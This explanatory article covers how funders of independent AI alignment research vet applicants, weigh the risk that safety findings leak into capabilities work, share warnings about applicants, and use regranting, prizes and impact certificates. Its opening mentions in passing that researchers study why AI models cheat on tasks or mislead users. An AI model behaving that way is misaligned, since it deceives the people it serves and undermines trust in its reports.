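# Trust in Funding Independent Alignment Research: Judging Applicants and Preventing Capabilities Leakage

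## Independent alignment research and the people who pay for it

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some researchers run experiments in which they train models, look inside them and try to work out why they cheat on a task or mislead a user. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as defining what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. Many alignment researchers have an employer, usually an AI company, a university, a nonprofit laboratory or a government institute. Independent alignment researchers work without an employer, alone or in loose groups, and live on grants that often last a year or less.

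Funders in other sciences seldom have to judge an applicant from scratch, because a university has already hired the person, a supervisor sees the work from week to week, a degree committee has examined a thesis, and referees have read the earlier papers. Some funders of AI safety work also require an institution behind the applicant. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds what, lists a $5 million fund from the company Mercor that pays only the researcher's institution, and an American government programme, AI Forge, that is open only to universities.

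An independent researcher has these supports only in part, if at all, and the grant maker (the person who investigates an application and recommends or decides whether to fund it) has to judge the application with what is available. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on one round of grants, describes a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent research. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up the grant, applied "a fairly high bar" to such work because it is hard to be productive in isolation. Gleave was reassured that Shimi had finished a PhD, wanted a job at an organisation eventually, and had about an hour a week of informal mentorship from an established researcher, which would provide some accountability. But the PhD was in another field, and the papers from it had six citations in total. Gleave did not know that field well enough to judge the papers, and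 relied mostly on Shimi's recent writing on AI.

### What a funder has to trust

A grant maker who funds an applicant is trusting that person to be competent, honest about the work, and discreet with ideas that could make AI systems more powerful, and a person can have any one of these qualities without the others.

Competence is the familiar concern. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists questions any employer would ask: can the applicant carry out the proposal, and how strongly do their former colleagues endorse them?

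Funders need applicants to be honest both in the pitch and after the money arrives. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which you want someone to serve your aims but cannot fully observe what they do. In *Lightcone Commons*, the announcement of a new funding platform, Oliver Habryka (2026) writes that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation "adversarial". Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grant maker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, says that grifters exist but that the great majority of applicants were fairly honest and well-intentioned.

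Discretion differs from competence and honesty, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a fund pays a researcher called Ines $50,000 to find out why language models stop following a safety instruction partway through a long task. In the fifth month, Ines finds the cause and a small change in training that fixes it. The same change lets a model reach the same performance with a third less computing power. Ines is plainly competent, and writes up the finding honestly and in full. If the write-up goes onto a public forum that evening, every company that trains large models can have both the safety fix and the efficiency gain by morning.

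A charity that funds heart disease research has to worry that a grantee will find nothing or make things up. A funder of alignment research also has to worry that a grantee will make a real discovery, report it honestly and cause harm by doing so. Funders of research on dangerous pathogens face the same risk, but most research funders don't. The risk is greater with talented researchers, since weak ones rarely find anything worth keeping quiet about. It is also hard to tell in advance whether an applicant will keep a dangerous idea private. Good papers are evidence of competence, and a funder can compare an applicant's old promises with their results, but someone who has successfully kept a dangerous idea private for three years has no evidence of it to show a funder.

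*Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, and also the research meant to make them do more. The computing power that Ines's finding saves is a *capabilities externality*, because it speeds up capabilities as a side effect of safety work. *Capabilities leakage* happens when the idea reaches people who use it to build more powerful AI. The finding is also an *information hazard*, meaning true information that can do harm if it spreads. Some forum authors say "exfohazard" when the danger lies in others learning it. Publishing might still be right if it brings *differential progress*, meaning progress that helps safety more than it helps capabilities. But there is also the *unilateralist's curse*: if ten researchers have made the same discovery and nine hold back, the one most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone.

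### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, is by far the largest funder and draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Little of this money is available to individuals. The largest single grant, $160 million, went to a new research organisation, and in September Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun making grants.

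The table gives Manifund's figures for the funders most relevant to someone applying alone. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice where one funder gives through another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund counts two grant funds in full.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Way in for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
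| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly finds its own grantees |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Rolling application |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet open | $45m | Rolling application |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11m | Short forms, grants up to $200,000 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not yet open | about $10m | Short proposal and a CV |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Public proposal on its website |
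| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Rolling application |

The table leaves out several larger funders because an unknown applicant is unlikely to reach them. The OpenAI Foundation, with perhaps $250 million for 2026, has no application process for AI safety work, and the Astralis Foundation doesn't accept unsolicited requests. Governments now fund alignment research too. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million.

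The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, guarantees consideration only to applicants who have already won a "speculation grant", a quick award from one of about 40 people with budgets for such grants. Its main round in 2026 recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations. Manifund gives chosen individuals a budget to award on their own judgement, a practice called *regranting*. A little funding is *retroactive*, paid after the results of the work are known. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, had paid out $75,000 in retroactive prizes by the end of September 2026.

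The Long-Term Future Fund, the best-known fund for individuals, mattered far more to independent researchers than its size suggests. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), it made over 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and its managers closed it in August 2026. One reason, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), was that many of the grants that most excited the fund's outgoing head, including some to individuals, also created the most legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. The fund's successor started with about $1 million and had published no grants by November. BlueDot has filled part of the gap with small awards. By 1 November it had made 1,276 of them for $9.15 million, or about $7,000 each. Over the two years in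 which the Long-Term Future Fund shrank and closed, the biggest funder's AI safety giving grew roughly sixfold.

### From form to decision

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, has described its process in more detail than most. The application form has four required sections, covering the applicant's current work, their plans for the money, the people involved, and logistics. Staff read each application as it comes in, give it ratings of one to five stars, and add subject tags and a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text.

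The application then goes to the evaluators, a group of outside thinkers whom Habryka mostly selects personally. They don't have to follow a rubric. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them if the money were theirs alone, and says at what point in each project's budget the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Habryka asks for at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and talks about soliciting thousands of applications. Fifty hours spread over a thousand applications would allow only three minutes each, but evaluators may skip applications outside their expertise.

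Funders likewise rank the evaluators they trust, or rank projects directly if they have the time. When two funders want to support the same project, software splits the cost in proportion to their budgets. For a $60,000 grant, a funder with $10 million to give would pay $50,000 and one with $2 million would pay $10,000. If only one of them wants to give the project a larger grant, that funder pays the extra amount alone.

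Once every funder has approved the final allocation, the staff do due diligence, check that an individual's project counts as charitable and, if the law requires it, arrange for a nonprofit to receive the money on the researcher's behalf. The planned wait was two months from deadline to decision, then up to another month for payment. Applicants who want money sooner may be able to get it from a "direct grantor", who has a budget for immediate grants and can reclaim the money from the next round.

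The published process includes a good deal to catch incompetence and some things to catch dishonesty. None of the form's four headings covers what the applicant would do with a result like Ines's. An evaluator could ask about this, but the process doesn't require it.

### What has been scarce

John Wentworth (2023), in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, recalled that for some years up to 2022 grant makers could generally fund whatever they found promising and have money left over, so the pressing problem was turning that money into new researchers. By July 2023 the position had reversed and money was scarce. Wentworth, an independent researcher living on a grant, was reporting what grant makers said in conversation, but a reply on behalf of the Long-Term Future Fund confirmed that it was short of money. One commenter traced the change to the collapse of the cryptocurrency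 exchange FTX in late 2022. FTX money had come with a low bar and had drawn people into the field, and when it vanished they stayed and applied to other funders.

By 2026 the complaint was that there were too few evaluators. In March Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, and that together they had directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Hazell made the estimate in twenty minutes and had low confidence in it; a wider definition, including programme heads and advisers, gave 70 to 90. Hazell's first-hand experience at Coefficient is stronger evidence. Coefficient regularly rejected proposals that plausibly deserved funding, or left them in the queue too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Grant makers are short of time partly because they also look for founders, design new programmes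 and advise existing grantees. Hazell spent about a third of the job on things other than grants.

Newer figures support this. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) expected each new recruit at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. In September, Coefficient still named staff time as its main constraint, and it had reduced its review so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funders in Manifund's November table, including the big ones that take no applications, add up to about $1.85 billion expected for 2026 and about 140 full-time staff. That staff count includes operations and communications, so it does not show that Hazell's number was too low.

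Not everyone agrees that a shortage of grant makers is the main constraint. Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement, and commenters were somewhat suspicious of it. One calculated that there were about 28 safety workers for every grant maker, which sounds manageable. A Coefficient grant maker replied that the better comparison is with the people who *could* be working on safety if someone funded them. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck and thought the community's bigger weakness was failing to notice important ideas that nobody rates.

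Money is also still short at the small end. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), which announces another new platform, calls grant-maker capacity the biggest bottleneck. But in the platform's first round, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and the $1 million available went to 33.

Both shortages hurt individual applicants most, because checking a stranger takes about as long however large the grant is. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted in 2023 that a known organisation might get $1 million more easily than an individual could get $10,000. To give away $30 million in a year in grants the size of Ines's, a grant maker would need to make 600, or nearly twelve a week.

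## Funding people whom trusted people vouch for

A grant maker who can't tell how good an applicant is can ask someone who has worked with that person. Funders can also ask each other whether they have had trouble with the applicant. Funders of alignment research already do both to some extent, and defenders of careful screening would like them to do so more systematically before they fund a stranger.

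### What a reference adds

In late 2025 MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 new researchers at a time with about 100 mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, and less to credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A reference was useful when the reader knew the referee and how freely that referee gave out praise.

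Written applications are also becoming easier to fake. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article based on 25 interviews, describes applicants who, on a call with a recruiter, could not discuss the experience on their résumés. Applicants can polish a résumé with a language model, but referees risk their own reputations by vouching for them. Referees may also know things that no form would reveal. Someone who shared an office with Ines for two years might know whether she chats about unpublished results.

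Charlie Steiner's *How to turn money into AI safety?* explains how funders come to depend on reputation, or "cred", which includes credentials, earlier work and standing with respected experts. A funder who offers money without screening applicants will attract pointless proposals. Checking each one properly takes a lot of work, as does monitoring a project closely enough to control the principal-agent problem. Steiner calls the usual checks, perhaps an hour's interview, weak vetting. Strong vetting would mean talking to the applicant every day for a week, or spending four days assessing whether the project is feasible, and then following up weekly. This would let a funder back good people who have no reputation. Because funders mostly can't do that with weak vetting, the field grows only as fast as people with cred can train others and pass some of it on.

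Steiner also warned that a reputation system can warp or stifle the research it is meant to select. For small grants, it might be cheaper to set a lower standard and accept more failures. That depends on how well weak vetting separates genuine applicants from frauds, which Steiner didn't claim to know.

### What one fund turned down

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) provides some evidence on that. It describes nine cases from the Long-Term Future Fund, where Linch (Linchuan Zhang) evaluated grants. The fund's vetting was of the weak kind. In a public question session that Linch hosted in September 2023, managers put the workforce at about one and a half full-time equivalents and reported more than 1,000 applications over the sixteen months to April 2023. That is roughly half a working day per application.

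Linch and colleagues read one buzzword-filled application carefully, discussed it and still could not tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research. A few community members had endorsed it, so the case should worry anyone who relies on vouching.

An academic proposed what looked like a new line of safety research in a field none of the managers knew. Linch asked around until a respected scientist in a neighbouring field explained that such work was common there. When another academic applied, the only expert Linch could find was an acquaintance whom colleagues trusted. The acquaintance didn't know the exact subfield but thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour.

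Other applicants had received grants from the fund before. One had produced no results, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. Another had done mediocre work, which Linch thought might be the most common reason for rejection on the list. A different funder had already rejected one project and, when Linch asked why, described serious problems with the project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Linch also investigated rumours that a colleague had passed on about an applicant, and found enough to reject the application. Linch's examples of grounds for such a rejection include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to colleagues and broken contracts.

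In one case, the caution was misplaced. Linch had started looking into some milder concerns about an applicant's history, then learned that another grant maker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. If the other grant maker had also asked around, heard the concerns and held back, nobody would have learned that they were baseless.

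Linch altered details to protect the applicants and picked cases that were interesting or involved a risk of harm, so the cases are poor evidence of how often such things happen. Most rejected projects just looked too weak to justify the funding.

Jeff Kaufman, commenting on the post, argued that the rare bad case was still worth worrying about, because a safety funder, unlike a start-up investor, can lose more than the money. A co-founder of Manifund replied that the best projects are probably much better than the worst are bad, which is the premise behind funding widely.

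### Why rejected projects are worse than average

Other grant makers or private donors later funded many of the projects in Linch's examples. Linch attributed this to *adverse selection*, meaning that the projects still looking for money tend to be worse than average because other funders have already turned the weak ones down.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 projects apply to Fund A and 200 of them are good. Fund A accepts 70% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones. It funds 140 good projects and 120 bad ones, so about 54% of its grants go to good projects. Of the 740 projects it rejects, 60 are good, or about 8%.

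All 740 rejected applicants then apply to Fund B, which judges as well as Fund A but whose mistakes are independent of Fund A's. Fund B accepts 42 of the 60 good projects and 102 of the 680 bad ones, so only 29% of its grants go to good projects. If nobody has told Fund B about the rejections, it will think the figure is 54%. With grants of $50,000, Fund A spends about $93,000 for each good project it supports, and Fund B about $171,000.

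If Fund B knows that Fund A rejected an applicant, it can demand better evidence. Fund A rejects 85% of bad projects and 30% of good ones, so by Bayes' rule a rejection divides the odds that a project is good by 0.85/0.30, or about 2.8. The evidence in the applicant's favour has to be 2.8 times as strong to offset this, and a good reference might be enough. Fund B could instead reject everyone Fund A rejected, which would avoid 102 bad grants but leave 42 good projects without funding.

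A rejection can mean less than this in practice. Linch wrote that a new grant maker can't easily tell whether other funders never saw a project, rejected it for good reasons or bad ones, or rejected it for reasons that don't matter to the new funder. One commenter added that the first funder may have run out of money. This was a real possibility in September 2023, because the Long-Term Future Fund was holding on to applications that would have passed its old bar and trying to refer them elsewhere.

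Some donors had made the opposite mistake. They told one of the fund's managers that they had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would also do so, but more slowly. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

### How funders check

The blogger Scott Alexander commented on Linch's post to ask why grant makers don't have a private channel where they can ask each other about an applicant. Linch answered that something like this was in the works and that looser versions already existed. Caleb Parikh, who led the organisation that ran the fund, said the fund and one team at Coefficient Giving had been comparing notes semi-systematically for about a year. They still could not do this for most applications, partly because of data protection.

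These checks also take time. A funder that decides in rounds can send out 40 names at once and ask for red flags, but one with rolling applications has to interrupt someone for every name and then wait for the slowest reply. Manifund's co-founder thought the effort worthwhile for grants above about $50,000. Of the roughly 20 grants Manifund had made by then, it had checked two with other funders.

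In the same discussion Linch drew up rules for what Funder A should tell Funder B.

| What Funder A knows | Tell Funder B? |
|---|---|
| The proposal fell below Funder A's bar | No |
| An earlier grant produced weak work that is public | No, if Funder B can judge it |
| Something the applicant said in confidence, such as a family tragedy that stopped a project | No |
| Funder A has funded this person before | Yes, unless it promised anonymity |
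| Funder A's opinion of work that is not public | Yes |
| Evidence about the applicant's character | Yes with consent; otherwise only Funder A's conclusion |
| An outside expert's view of work in a field Funder B doesn't know | Yes |

Funder A mostly tells Funder B things that Funder B could not find out alone. The first row fits badly with the arithmetic above, in which knowing only that a project was rejected lowers the chance that it is good from 20% to 8%. But applicants can report a rejection themselves. One commenter proposed asking about earlier rejections on application forms, and Linch agreed that a standard question would help.

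### Fellowships as a filter

An unknown applicant can earn a reference through a selective training programme. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) covers 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 programme. A language model screened them first and passed 1,991. The mentors' research groups then reviewed 804, chosen mostly for their scores in research, technical and soft skills. The groups ranked 189, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants.

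Funders have benefited from this filtering. The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money in 2023 partly because MATS participants applied for grants to continue their research, and the fund considered their applications better than usual.

A mentor can observe a fellow for about three months. Some organisations that MATS interviewed thought this was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. The difference matters a great deal if the fellow's next step is a grant to work alone. These organisations also wanted mentors to give fellows a structured evaluation at the end, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

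MATS asks applicants for two references. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) reports that in the summer 2026 round, research groups ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of the rest. Applicants with a referee from an unrelated industry were ranked less often than those without one (4.4% against 9.2%). But the reviewers could see the references, so if they trust people from safety organisations, they will rank the applicants those people recommend higher whether or not the trust is justified.

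Fellows' performance in the programme is a better test. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) looks at 86 people from the previous cohort. Mentors gave those with a referee at a safety organisation an average of 7.65 out of 10, and the others 7.31. Among the 59 who also had scores from a central review of their applications, the type of referee added nothing to the prediction once MATS accounted for those scores. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) found that the rest of the application didn't predict the ratings well either.

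The sample is small and contains only people who got in, so it can't show how many weak candidates the references kept out. Both reference analyses also looked only at where the referee worked. The case for vouching depends on whether a warm reference from a trusted person predicts better work than a lukewarm one, and neither analysis tested that.

### Warnings in private

A commenter called Yellow objected to sharing negative information about applicants privately. Linch had argued against publishing rejections because some of the information is private, criticising a weak applicant in public is "punching down", and people can come to accept a subjective verdict as fact. Yellow replied that all of these problems also arise in private channels, and that the last is arguably worse there.

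Yellow then said that plagiarism and faked data call for a public statement, and that each funder should get expert opinions of a proposal for itself, especially when the expert is only somebody's acquaintance. In Yellow's view, someone who fails once on a small grant should be free to try again elsewhere, and private warnings make sense only after repeated failures.

Linch agreed in part, and was much more reluctant to share doubts about competence than doubts about character. But Linch considered the case of the academic with the unoriginal idea a problem of character, because the application had misrepresented the work. Linch also doubted that other funders would have the time or the contacts to discover the misrepresentation, and would be "sad but not too surprised" to find such a case among the grants Linch had recommended.

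Competence and character are hard to separate here. An academic who overstates the novelty of an idea may be dishonest or may not know the literature, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. But the fund rarely gave rejected applicants reasons in this much detail. Linch remembered writing elaborate feedback for one applicant and being talked out of sending it, probably rightly. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they would not tell the applicant. Manifund's co-founder suggested a channel where only grant makers could post but anyone could read, and guessed that Manifund could share 97% of its thoughts there, though the other 3% presumably includes the most serious warnings.

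Consent would solve part of the data protection problem. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) points out that many application forms let candidates agree to have their data shared with other employers. The post suggests using this consent to build a shared database of promising people whom a programme had turned down. Applicants have an obvious reason to agree to that, but much less reason to let funders exchange warnings about them.

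Shared information can also make funders' mistakes more alike, as Linch acknowledged. In the example, Fund B funded 42 good projects that Fund A had missed because its mistakes were independent of Fund A's. If Fund B phones the same referees, it will tend to miss the same people, and if its judgements match Fund A's exactly, it will fund nobody Fund A missed. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suggested deferring to other evaluators more in fields where most of them investigate for themselves, and less where most of them copy each other.

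Alignment funding already relies on few independent judgements. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the philanthropic money. In 2023, the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund also worked there. Linch said at the time that the fund was trying to rely less on Coefficient Giving's opinions.

### People whom nobody in the field knows

Vouching favours people who already have friends in the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, said his reaction to a stranger's application is "Well, now I have to vet you." With someone he knows, it is "so much easier". Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, published his comments in December 2025 in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The article describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in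 a few cities, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. One example it gives is the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant makers.

The Long-Term Future Fund's applicants came largely from one community. Parikh skimmed about 200 applications in 2023 and estimated that 50 to 60% of applicants had heard of the fund through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Fewer than 5% had found it by searching online. Daniel Eth, another manager of the fund, thought the field was losing contributions from many researchers, particularly academics, who might work on alignment but don't get on with that community.

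*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into the field and seven people involved in hiring. Five interviewees involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested whether a candidate had attended the right events and knew the vocabulary. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from elsewhere. Seven of the professionals no longer felt that carrying on was sustainable. Most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so they may be more frustrated than average. The interviews were mainly about jobs, and although some interviewees had met similar obstacles when applying for grants, the article does not establish how far the pattern extends to funding.

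MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) describes a filter of this kind that MATS uses. Applicants rank a set of AI risks and get a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matches a reference ordering. This will catch people who have never thought about the subject, but it will also mark down anyone who has thought about it for years and disagrees with the reference ordering. MATS (2026) recommended keeping the score as an effective screen that takes little effort to run, without trusting it blindly.

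Research collaboration looks more open than funding. *What holds AI safety together?*, a provisional study of co-authorship across 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, finds universities at the centre of the network. But it also finds that a small group of researchers with several affiliations holds the network together, and a newcomer who has worked with one of them starts with a large advantage.

MATS's research groups were nearly three times as likely to rank applicants who already had a referee at a safety organisation as those who did not, although a fellowship is supposed to help people without such contacts. Still, 140 of the 189 people they ranked had no such referee.

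## Funding widely and paying for results

A funder who can't tell which strangers are good can fund a lot of them and expect most of the grants to fail. Austin Chen, co-founder of Manifund, argued for this in the comments on Linch's post about rejected projects. A university choosing its next class needs a high average, because students benefit from each other and from the university's prestige. A seed investor, who buys into companies very early, can accept 99 failures as long as they don't miss the one company that grows a thousandfold in value. Chen thought funding for alignment and similar causes was closer to seed investment, although its results are much harder to measure.

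In Chen's experience, the best projects often look unpromising at first. Chen's company, the prediction-market site Manifold, "looked pretty sketchy" when it applied to Scott Alexander's grants programme, and the start-up programme Y Combinator turned it down. Alexander funded it anyway. If many good alignment projects begin like this, a strict funder will reject future successes along with the failures.

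Jeff Kaufman objected that a bad grant can do harm beyond wasting money. His examples were a grantee whose outreach is combative and unconvincing, and one who judges information hazards poorly and acts without consulting others. The second grantee might post a finding like Ines's the evening they made it.

### What a screen costs

Chen answered with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the low-harm set, one project is worth +1000, four are worth −100 each and the other 95 are worth 0. In the high-harm set, two projects are worth +1000 each and three are worth −1000 each. Chen would fund freely in the low-harm case and filter carefully in the high-harm case. Chen guessed that reality is closer to the low-harm case.

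Suppose a funder has a screen that removes half of the harmful projects and, by mistake, 30% of the successes. On average, the totals are:

| | Fund all 100 | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Low-harm set | +600 | +500 |
| High-harm set | −1000 | −100 |

In the low-harm set, screening removes 300 points of success and 200 points of harm. In the high-harm set, it removes 600 points of success and 1,500 points of harm, which is a big improvement but still worse than funding nothing. This screen is worth using when the total harm is between 60% and 140% of the total benefit. Above that range, the funder should fund nothing.

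These totals leave out the cost of the duds. At $50,000 a grant, funding all 100 projects costs $5 million. If the screen also removed half of the duds, the cost would fall to about $2.5 million. A total of +500 for $2.5 million is better value than +600 for $5 million, as long as there are other projects to spend the savings on. So Chen's argument is strongest where money is plentiful and evaluators are scarce, which roughly describes the largest funder in 2026 but not the small funds that most individuals apply to.

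Funders also know least about the numbers for harm. A company that uses a leaked idea two years later has no reason to mention where the idea came from.

### Regranting

Regranting applies Chen's view by letting many people make grants independently. Each regrantor finds a project or picks one from the public proposals on Manifund's website, then decides how much of a donor's money to give it. Manifund checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission, then sends the money, sometimes within a week.

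In 2023 an anonymous donor provided up to $400,000 each for five well-known experts to give out as grants, and Manifund gave 11 other people about $50,000 each to do the same. Some of the 11 had little or no record as grant makers, and Manifund called choosing them "hits-based delegating". The experts turned out to be busy, and although Evan Hubinger made nine grants, much of their money went unspent until the last weeks of the year. Then so many recommendations arrived at once that Manifund had to refuse two it would normally have approved.

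That round also produced Manifund's favourite success. Four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and colleagues $143,000 to spend six months studying how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The group became a research organisation called Timaeus, which merged in June 2026 into Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the early grants as if they had bought shares. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023. If Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of the $160 million, its share is $32 million, or 53 times what it raised that year. The $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting up to then.

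The 20% is a guess, and if the true figure is below about 14%, this one success would no longer pay for the whole programme. The calculation also measures only how much money a project later raised, which mostly shows that Coefficient Giving came to agree with the regrantors.

Timaeus was not much of a gamble on strangers either, since Hubinger, who gave most of the money, had mentored Hoogland at MATS. In the review *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund employee Richardson (2025) presents this as regranting at its best, because donors benefit from Hubinger's private knowledge. Richardson also thought that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding without Manifund, but with a delay of several months.

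Some other early grants went to people working alone. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million. A $25,000 grant paid for six months of work by Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who released a widely used software library for studying the inside of language models. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute.

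Manifund thinks a few such successes can prove the programme's value. That is true if Chen is right about the harms, but if Kaufman is right, donors also need to see the worst grants. Richardson's review comes closest to listing them. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a new AI test whose details were confidential. Richardson worried that it might speed up capabilities, because developers can use a good test as a training signal, but the public description gave too little detail to tell. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing platform run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson considered that a reasonable use of money but a poor use of a regrantor, and Hendrycks objected to its inclusion on the list.

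Regranting relieves the donor of judging whether an applicant is competent, but the donor has to trust the regrantor instead. Publishing every grant with the regrantor's reasons helps outsiders check the regrantor's judgment. Publication doesn't help an applicant whose project description is hazardous, and Manifund recommends that other funders make the grants that are unsuited to publication.

Letting regrantors decide alone also risks the unilateralist's curse, as Linch warned. If 13 regrantors consider a harmful project and each independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving it, there is a 75% chance that at least one funds it. Requiring two to agree would lower that chance to 38%. Real regrantors don't all read every proposal, so the true figures are probably lower.

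The same arithmetic supports funding a strange but excellent project that nine in ten experts would dismiss. Manifund wants one person to decide on each grant because this encourages speculative grants and avoids the problems of committees. A funder could keep most of that benefit by asking for a second signature only where a project could do serious harm.

In the 2025 round, which ran until June 2026, regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists 146 grants, an average of about $14,000 each. Many went to individuals, including two payments of $10,000 for three months of work on a tool for testing AI models. Manifund advises regrantors to look for small projects that bigger funders haven't noticed, but a quarter of the money went to two organisations, Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced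 for 2025 made none of the 146 grants.

### Prizes and payment afterwards

With a prize, the funder doesn't have to judge applicants. The funder announces a sum and what it is for, people do the work at their own expense, and judges choose which results win the money. Retroactive funding needs only a funder who values the finished work, not a contest. In November 2025, for instance, a Manifund regrantor paid about $1,000 towards the cost of presenting a poster at a workshop.

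With a prize, the applicant's pitch and promise to do the work no longer matter. But researchers need money to live on in the meantime, so a prize suits people with savings or another job. It also gives researchers a reason to show off their findings, which would push someone like Ines towards publishing unless the judges accept entries in confidence.

Small prizes have had mixed results. The newsletter ChinaTalk offered $6,000 for essays making bold predictions about China. It found a winner, but Manifund (2024), which handled the entries, received fewer than it had hoped, and most lacked the concrete predictions it wanted. Manifund also helped run a scheme that paid $16,000 to 12 projects for Manifold's users. The judges found the monthly evaluations slow and not much fun, and finished the last one a month late. Investors could buy shares in the projects beforehand, but the best projects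 had attracted no investment, so a simple prize would probably have worked as well.

### Impact certificates

Those shares are called impact certificates, and they are meant to give researchers money to live on. *Impact Markets*, by Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, compared them to venture capital for charity. A project offers shares in an auction. If the bids reach its minimum, the project gets the money and the investors get shares, which they can trade. Once the work is finished, a charitable funder can buy the shares for whatever it thinks the results are worth.

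In an example from Manifund, a team asks for $5,000, and an investor buys half of the project's certificates for $3,000, which values the project at $6,000. The investor would get $10,000 if a funder later paid $20,000 for the whole project, and would lose the $3,000 if nobody wanted to buy it. The charitable funder pays nothing for failed projects and leaves the screening to people with money at stake.

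Alexander and Manifold tried this in 2023 with projects related to forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*, investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. The judges valued the results at about $21,000, and the organisers raised that to $31,000 by deliberately overpaying for two projects they liked. Three projects made a profit. One investor turned $300 into $7,500 by backing a rationality course at the University of Maryland that had 60 students instead of the expected 10.

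The investors predicted the judges' preferences poorly. Their largest investment, $8,000, went to a project that the judges saw little point in. Nobody invested in a prediction-market news site that the judges later valued at $6,000, because its founder had priced it at $20,000. Waiting for results also did not settle every disagreement. For one unfinished project in India, one judge recommended $50,000, while the median recommendation of the five judges was $1,000. Alexander rated the trial 4 out of 10.

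A larger round followed in 2024. Alexander first gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, and the projects that missed out could then sell certificates. Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider buying the certificates later. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. Some of this was in effect regranting, because Manifund had given 24 volunteers $500 each of a donor's money to invest. The design also caused adverse selection, since Alexander had already funded the obviously good projects.

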